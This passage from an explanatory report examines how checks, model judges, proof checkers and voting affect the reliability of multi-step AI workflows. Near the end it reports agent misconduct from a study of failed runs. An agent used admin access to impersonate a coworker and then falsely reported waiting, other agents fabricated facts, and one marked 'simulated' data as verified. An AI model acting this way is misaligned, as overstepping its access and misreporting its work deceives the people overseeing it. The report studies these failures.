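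(1 − p)f / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

For example, a step might succeed 90% of the time and have a check that accepts 10% of wrong outputs (f) and rejects 5% of correct ones (r). Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 wrong ones, 10 pass, so about 1.2% of the 865 accepted outputs are wrong. If 20 steps in a row each have such a check and errors are independent, all 20 accepted outputs are correct about 79% of the time, compared with 12% without checks.

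The same check does much less for a hard step. If the step succeeds only 20% of the time, 190 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones pass, so about 30% of what the check accepts is wrong.

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − r)/f, where r is the false rejection rate and f is the false acceptance rate. The multiplier here is 9.5, so odds of 9 to 1 become 85.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 4 become only about 2.4 to 1. The false acceptance rate matters far more than the false rejection rate. Eliminating false rejections would raise the multiplier to only 10, while halving false acceptances would double it to 19.

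### What retries add

The 79% figure holds only if every step eventually produces an output that passes. With one attempt per step, each step passes 86.5% of the time, and only 5.5% of runs get through all 20 checks. With up to three attempts per step, 95% of runs do.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of retries. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes. After up to N independent attempts, the probability of ending with a correct accepted output is

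[p(1 − r)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The second factor is the probability that any attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. For the step that succeeds 20% of the time, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
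| 3 | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Retries turn unfinished cases into right and wrong answers in the same proportion, about 70 to 30.

When cases differ in difficulty, retries increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose a step succeeds on 98% of attempts for nine tenths of its cases and on 18% of attempts for the rest, which still averages 90%. With one attempt, 1.2% of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. With unlimited retries, the share rises to 3.4%, because the hard cases are retried until an output passes the check, whether or not it is correct. The chance that 20 such steps are all correct falls from 79% to about 50%.

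Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, saw this effect when models wrote programs and retried until one passed a set of tests. They assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. Even if attempts were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was sometimes zero when the penalty was larger than the benefit.

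A check without retries can also lower the success rate. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues in a single attempt. When a model accepted only the fixes it scored above 0.5, the share fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

### What different checks establish

The table ranks the main kinds of check by what a pass establishes:

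| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true in every case it covers | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Reading back the world's state | The record had the required value when the code read it | Whether the value will last, and whether it was the right one to require |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results for the tested inputs | All other inputs |
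| Schema | The output has the required form | Whether the content is right |
| Person | A reviewer considers the output correct | Whether the reviewer is right |
| Model judge | A model labels the output as correct | Whether the label is right, and whether the judge shares the first model's errors |

A check by code establishes a definite fact, though often a narrow one. Checks by people and models rank lower because a pass records only the checker's opinion. The shop can get only an opinion on many questions, such as whether a photo shows a cracked kettle.

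Unit tests accept more wrong programs than their exactness suggests. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a much larger set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. Both can be right, because Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

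### How accurate model judges are

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge code changes that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real software issues. The judges read the issue and the change but could not run anything. The software's own tests then showed which changes worked. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grading of legal answers with the judgement of human raters. The table combines these results with Iyengar's figures for unit tests and for a set of eight model judges that assessed mathematics answers:

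| Check | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, code changes | 66% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, code changes | 66% | 10% | 1.4 |
| One of eight judges at random, mathematics | 51% | 7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, code changes | 40% | 22% | 1.9 |
| Unit tests, GPT-4o's programs | 31% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Model judge, legal answers | 3% | 15% | 26 |

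The rates for code changes are medians across the 35 agents, so their multipliers are approximate. If 40% of an agent's changes are wrong, that share falls to about 26% among the changes GPT-6 Sol approves and about 34% among those GPT-5 mini approves. The zero for unit tests follows from the comparison, since the larger set of tests contains the original ones. The legal judge, by contrast, often rejected correct answers because they were not detailed enough. Its false acceptances were only 0.9% of all answers, so the multiplier of 26 is a rough estimate.

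Judges err more often by being too lenient than too strict. *SLMJury*, a comparison of small models as judges, found that roughly 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. In Li's data, judges also accepted more of the failed changes when these came from stronger agents. On the same issues, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the top half of the agents than for the bottom half. A judge may therefore become less useful when a stronger model replaces the one it judges.

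Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority of nine randomly chosen calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the odds multiplier fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single call did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found strong overlap between the mistakes of different kinds of judge. In 73 of 84 cases where one specialised judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

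Combining different kinds of check can catch more errors than using one kind alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into records of agents carrying out clinical tasks. A rule-based program caught 71% of the errors and a majority of model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. But a combined check also rejects any correct output that either part rejects, so its false rejection rate is higher.

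A judge's verdict also has to reach the code that controls the workflow. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers found 23 defects and the system's quality gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, however, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these concerned the order confirmation or the cart. Its scoring form had no category for such defects, so it scored nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

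Human reviewers make mistakes too. In a set of web-agent runs that Li also analysed, two experts both judged 84 of the runs and agreed on 89.3% of them. Because the experts disagreed on about one run in ten, their labels can't be used to show that a check is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### What proof checking adds

A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so checking no longer depends on years of human work.

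On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

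None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. That alone is weak evidence for proof checking, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a single error had a 55% chance of falling among the manuscripts without code. The stronger reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, including a step that depends on a wrong sign.

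Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to state. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. At the refund desk, a developer could prove that "no refund exceeds the price paid" for a program that never issues refunds.

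Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check doesn't cover the conjecture. Comparing the formal and written statements can be a large job. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

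*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations into Lean compile but get the meaning wrong, using 227 university-level statements translated by models. One agent's translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted their form, for 87.2% of the statements. Two model judges also accepted the meaning for only 57.7% of the statements, so about a third of the translations that compiled failed the judges' check. The judges sometimes rejected faithful translations, so the true share with the wrong meaning is probably a little lower. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for its own single-attempt translations.

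Checking a theorem doesn't establish that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't match the written proof. A theorem that Lean has checked still holds, provided it is stated correctly, but anyone who relies on a step in the written proof has to check that step separately.

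Translation can also cause false rejections. *LeanSide* describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. It rarely accepted a wrong proof, however.

The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences, passed Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The kernel had failed to check one part of a definition, according to Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old version of an independent checker accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. One has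 a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent, though bugs in the compiler or in the software running the kernel could still cause errors (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof would now have to get past several programs, which makes a false acceptance far less likely than with any of the judges above.

### Calibrated thresholds

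The refund desk has no formal definition of "damaged", so it can't prove that a decision is right, but it can choose how strict its judge is. Many judges return a score, such as the estimated probability that a decision is right, and the harness accepts decisions that score above a threshold. Conformal methods use past cases to set this threshold so that the false acceptance rate has a known limit.

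Suppose the shop has 199 past decisions that turned out to be wrong, with the judge's score for each. It sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these scores and accepts only decisions that score above it. If a new wrong decision resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It passes only if it ranks in the top ten, which has probability 10/200, or 5%. In general, if the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, a new wrong decision passes with probability at most k/(n + 1). With fewer than 19 wrong decisions on record, no threshold can guarantee 5%.

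This works even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge will then reject most correct decisions too. The limit is also an average, so the judge might accept 1% of wrong decisions about kettles and 20% of those about clothes and still meet it.

The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 cases is equally likely. As with the rule of three, a new model or product range can break this assumption, and so can customers who have learned which phrases score well. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive cases also breaks it. For example, a bad batch of kettles could produce fifty near-identical complaints in a week.

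Retries also weaken the limit. If the model makes three wrong attempts at a case and each has a 5% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 15%.

Iyengar's tests show why a change of model requires a new threshold. Nineteen reward models, which are trained to score answers, assessed mathematics answers from a smaller and a larger Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still did so, which is what chance would produce. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, because a program either passes or fails.

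Reusing a judge's old error rates can also distort a success rate estimated from its verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 87% of correct outputs and 66% of wrong ones. The share it accepts then rises by only 21 points, from 66% to 87%, as the true success rate goes from 0% to 100%. If a new version's wrong outputs are more convincing and the judge accepts 70% of them, a correction based on the old rates can overstate the success rate by up to 19 points. When Li corrected the judges' scores for new agent versions using the previous versions' error rates, the average error in comparing versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Both Li and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommend checking samples of current outputs instead.

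### From step bounds to a whole workflow

Suppose each step has a known limit on how often it goes wrong when its input is correct. If a run goes wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong. The probability that a run of N steps goes wrong is therefore at most the sum of the limits:

P(run goes wrong) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

This is the union bound. It doesn't require the errors to be independent, which makes it useful for steps that share a model. To keep the total failure rate to at most 1% over 20 steps, the shop can allow each step an error rate of 0.05%. If the errors were independent, 0.9995²⁰, or 99.005%, of runs would succeed, so the failure rate would be 0.995%, just under the bound. If the errors tend to occur in the same runs, the true failure rate could be much lower than 1%.

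Few judges could meet such a limit. If a judge rejects 5% of correct outputs and no more than 0.05% of the outputs it accepts can be wrong, it can accept at most about 0.43% of wrong outputs from a step that succeeds 90% of the time. For a step that succeeds 20% of the time, the maximum is about 0.012%. Even the strict legal judge accepted about 3% of wrong answers.

Testing each step separately also takes far more cases than testing the whole workflow. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 0.05% at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 clean cases. But if each of 20 limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the union bound gives no confidence that all of them hold. An overall confidence of 95% requires 99.75% confidence in each limit, which takes about 12,000 clean cases per step, or 240,000 in total. Testing the workflow end to end would support the same 1% claim with only 300 clean runs.

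Limiting each step's error rate becomes more practical when code enforces most of the steps. If exact checks rule out errors in 16 of the 20 steps, the shop can allow each of the other four an error rate of 0.25%, and needs about 1,750 test cases without an error for each one. If it later changes the prompt for one of those four steps, it can retest that step alone, as long as the change doesn't affect the other steps' inputs.

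## Repeating a small step and taking a vote

Some steps have no exact check, and most model judges can't protect a long workflow because they accept too many wrong answers. The harness can run such a step several times and keep the most common answer. The refund desk can repeat its Decide step freely because the harness pays nobody until the vote ends. Voting removes nearly all errors when they are rare and scattered, but it increases errors on a step where the model is usually wrong.

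### First to lead by k votes

The simplest vote takes a fixed number of samples and picks the majority answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that needs fewer samples on average: the harness keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. Here k is the required lead, not the number of attempts as in pass^k. If k is 3, sampling stops after three answers if they are all the same, but takes at least five if one of them differs.

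Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by w + k votes to w. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the correct answer wins. If a step succeeds 90% of the time, the odds for one sample are 9 to 1. Requiring a lead of three raises the odds to 729 to 1, a probability of 99.86%, and takes 3.7 votes on average.

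The formula assumes the samples are independent. Separate calls with the same prompt come close to this, because no call receives another's answer. But p has to be the success rate on the step being voted on. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on average may be right only 40% of the time on one step, and most of its samples for that step will then usually be wrong.

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p at 90%, a 90% chance of a run without errors takes a lead of 5 for a thousand steps, 8 for a million and 11 for a billion. With p at 99.9%, a run of 1,048,575 steps has these chances:

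| Required lead | Errors per step | Chance of a run without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single sample) | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The size of each step affects the cost much more. If one call has to make m moves, its answer is correct with probability p^m. Wrong answers can go wrong in many places, so they rarely match each other either, and it may take a long time for any answer to build up a lead. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/p^m. If p is 99%, putting 100 moves in each call costs about 2.7 times as much as putting one in each, and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much, apart from a small saving because a slightly smaller lead is enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, so in practice the cheapest step may be somewhat larger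 than a single move.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the technology company Cognizant, tested the rule in a system called MAKER, which had to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that tried to write out a whole solution had failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

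MAKER made one move per call. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The researchers first measured several models' error rates on sampled moves and estimated what a full run would cost with each. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, because more accurate reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more. A lead of three votes was enough for an estimated 95% chance of success.

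The harness also rejected any answer that was badly formatted or reached 750 tokens, and sampled again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misjudged which moves were legal, then kept repeating the same reasoning until it hit the length limit.

All 1,048,575 moves in the full run were correct. The first three votes decided the great majority of them, but one move took 18 votes. In two wrong answers published for that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. Both chose the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as different answers and their votes were not added together.

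Even on this uniform task, the errors were not fully independent. If every move had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of these double errors. An earlier test ran 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. But at about one error per 1,000 moves, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the test could easily have missed a moderate overlap.

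The puzzle is also an unusually favourable case because the prompt included a method for solving it: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and make the only other legal move in between. Meyerson and colleagues concede that a short program can solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study how well models carry out a known plan. Their evidence on tasks without a supplied plan is preliminary. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini split multiplications into smaller problems itself and voted on each stage. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

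### Steps where the majority is wrong

The same voting rule failed on a much shorter puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, which starts with a row of n red checkers and n blue checkers separated by one empty cell. The player swaps the two colours by sliding a checker into the empty cell or jumping it there over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers a side. The prompt again contained the strategy, and the model made one move per call.

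In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate below 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. When it erred, it usually chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, for example by leaving one checker out of a long row of identical red ones.

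More votes make a step less reliable when the model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. Suppose 194 of the 195 moves never fail, and the model gets the remaining one right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With a single sample per move, 40% of runs succeed. If the model is sampled until one answer leads by three votes, 23% succeed, and with a lead of ten, under 2% do. A developer who put the average success rate per move, 99.7%, into the voting formula would expect almost every run to succeed with a lead of three.

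Pushkin and Abbe call their remedy LEAD. For each move, it works like this:

1. The harness samples several single-move answers. If all of them agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current board and also from the boards one or two moves earlier.
3. The harness discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the current move.
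4. The harness repeats this until one answer leads by three votes.

The earlier starting points help because a move can be hard from one board but easy as part of a longer sequence. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from the board just before it, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. One vote from each starting point gives an average accuracy of 75%, which is enough for voting to work.

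The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle. The versions of LEAD here used the current board and the one before it:

| Method | 11 a side | 12 a side | 13 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on single moves | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| LEAD without looking past the current move | 100% | 32% | 28% |
| LEAD without earlier starting points | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from the earlier starting points. Looking ahead without them did no better than ordinary voting on the two larger puzzles. On the puzzle with 13 checkers a side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

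LEAD looks ahead only if the first answers disagree, so it can't catch a mistake that all of them share. On the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 votes all agree on it in 17% of cases, and 70 votes in only 0.06%. If it gives that answer every time, adding votes will never trigger the lookahead.

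Most of the errors came from copying out the board. In a real workflow, a developer could avoid these for less money by having the model name only its move and leaving the copying to ordinary code, which can do it perfectly. Pushkin and Abbe also suggest numbering the checkers so that the model is less likely to lose one, but they did not test this.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing, allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report exactly this rate for a system built at their company, Lyzr. The system splits office tasks such as checking invoices into small actions and gives each to five inexpensive models, each with an error rate of 5%. If their votes are too divided, it adds more models, up to 13.

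The number does not appear to be a count of observed errors. The paper's appendix derives its defect rates from the binomial formula for independent votes:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over every j greater than n/2

Here p is the error rate of one vote, n is the number of votes and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of them are wrong. The formula gives an error rate of about 0.12% with 5 votes and about 1 per million with 13. The reported figure for 13 votes is 3.4 per million, which seems to be the standard itself rather than a result of the formula. By the rule of three, showing through testing that the error rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error.

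The formula for 13 votes also doesn't describe how the system works. The published algorithm stops when three of five answers match, so it accepts a mistake that three models share. If errors are independent, at least three of five models are wrong about 1,160 times per million. Some of the paper's examples add votes after a three-to-two split, but four matching wrong answers would still pass, and at least four models are wrong about 30 times per million.

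The assumption of independence matters even more. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and they give a formula for this case:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (rate with independent votes) + ρp

With a correlation ρ of 0.08 and p at 5%, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is much lower than a single model's error rate, but over a thousand times the claimed rate. The paper states that the design tolerates a correlation of up to about 0.99, but its own formula gives a maximum of about 0.00005 for 13 votes.

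Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. They report that voting failed only on ambiguous tasks and tasks that needed specialised knowledge. At the refund desk, deciding whether a dented box counts as damage is one such task.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Asking the same model again usually adds little when the question calls for judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimated the correlation between voters' scores. A correlation of 1 means that two voters always lean the same way on the same case. For repeated samples from one model, the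 median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its usual answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini, the model that made a million correct moves in MAKER, was wrong in 36% to 43% of such cases when asked directly. Voting with the same model can therefore work very well for one kind of step and poorly for another.

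Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. In their theoretical model, voters with an error rate e and a correlation ρ can never bring the majority's error rate below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 1.7%, or 17,000 errors per million, however many models vote.

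Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models agreed more often, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may make the votes less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

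As a result, a panel may do no better than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The table compares majority votes from that study and the Colombian one with the best single model in each:

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
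| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Sentence pairs, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the researchers chose the best one using its results on the same questions. A team that has to choose in advance might pick a worse one, and Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average judge. In addition, the answers counted as correct for the sentence pairs were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

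The number of independent votes that a panel of n models is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, as on MNLI, are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. This correlation is on the same scale as the 0.08 in Patel and colleagues' paper and almost five times as high, though the tasks were different. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI pairs. With independent errors, this should have happened less than once.

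*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a case on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A shared influence that correlates the voters' errors but only lowers their accuracy from 95% to 70% on some cases therefore means that more voters are needed, but voting still works. If the influence lowers accuracy to 40%, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of those cases instead of zero, as happened with the hard moves in Checkers Jumping.

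Even cleverer ways of combining answers must fail whenever all the models are wrong, if they work by picking one of the models' answers, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models that Chen tested on 330 mathematics problems failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could get more than 94.8% right. Estimates from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8.1%, and a few of the failures could be errors in the answer key.

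Developers can try to make a single model's errors less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that an unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a related idea on competition mathematics, giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not help. Rewording may still be useful where the form of the input causes the errors, as it did with long rows of checkers, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

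The number of votes required for approval should also depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong refund costs the shop much more than sending a valid claim to a person, the shop could require six of seven models to approve instead of four. Li and Hai estimated the best threshold for each panel from half of their cases and tested it on the other half. Accounting for costs reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority, and also accounting for correlated errors reduced it by 16%. To set such a threshold, the shop needs past decisions it knows were right or wrong, because it can't tell from the votes alone how often the models are wrong together.

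## What step-by-step checks miss and what they cost

A workflow can pass all its checks and still do the wrong thing, because each check covers only what the developer expected of that step. The checks also take time, money and upkeep, and they reject requests the developer didn't foresee. Whether they are worth it depends partly on how well an agent would do without them, and agents are improving quickly.

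### Failures that pass every check

Suppose the owner of the cracked kettle also writes that it gave them an electric shock. The refund desk extracts the order number and the reason, approves the refund, pays $40 once and sends a correct email. Every step passes its checks, but nobody at the shop learns that the shop is selling a dangerous kettle. The developer gave no step the job of reporting hazards, so no check could fail when the report was missing.

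Step-by-step checks can also miss a requirement that spans several steps. Suppose the shop wants to spend at most $60 on any complaint. One step refunds the $40 price, another refunds $10 for postage, and a third grants a goodwill credit of up to $25. Each step can stay within its own limit while the shop spends up to $75 in total. The harness can prevent this by keeping a running total and rejecting any payment that would take it above $60. But if a $25 credit and the postage go out first, only $25 remains for the $40 refund, which is the one payment the shop's policy requires. Something therefore still has to decide how to divide the money sensibly before the first payment.

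A false belief can pass from step to step in a valid format. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, leading to a wrong action even though no single component appears to have failed. A schema that requires a procedure number would not catch the error, because the outdated procedure has one.

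In a case Wang and colleagues describe, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A check on the form of those reports would have passed all of them.

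If the first step gets the goal wrong, later steps can correctly carry out the wrong task. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent garbled the question or replaced it with a different one before passing it to its team. The agents that wrote the answer never received the original question, and a check that used their version would have compared the answer with the wrong question.

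The harness and the services around it can also fail. Wan and colleagues left one model out of their ranking because a safety filter in front of it had blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed. Counting the blocked runs as the model's failures would have put its success rate at about 11%.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for where failures began in 95 published runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents divide up a task. Most tasks were questions that required browsing the web or working with files. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the final failure, any evidence against it in the record, and the controls that could have caught it.

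In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came 18% of the way through the run, but the failure became visible much later. In 42% of all 95 runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it had never run. Some agents passed placeholder text to a tool instead of a real key or file path, and the tool reported success.

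In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

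These figures suggest that many failures were avoidable with information the system already had. They don't show that agents ignore 88% of the evidence against their errors, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which an agent notices and corrects its mistake will often succeed.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded, usually with a new plan or a retry. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop.

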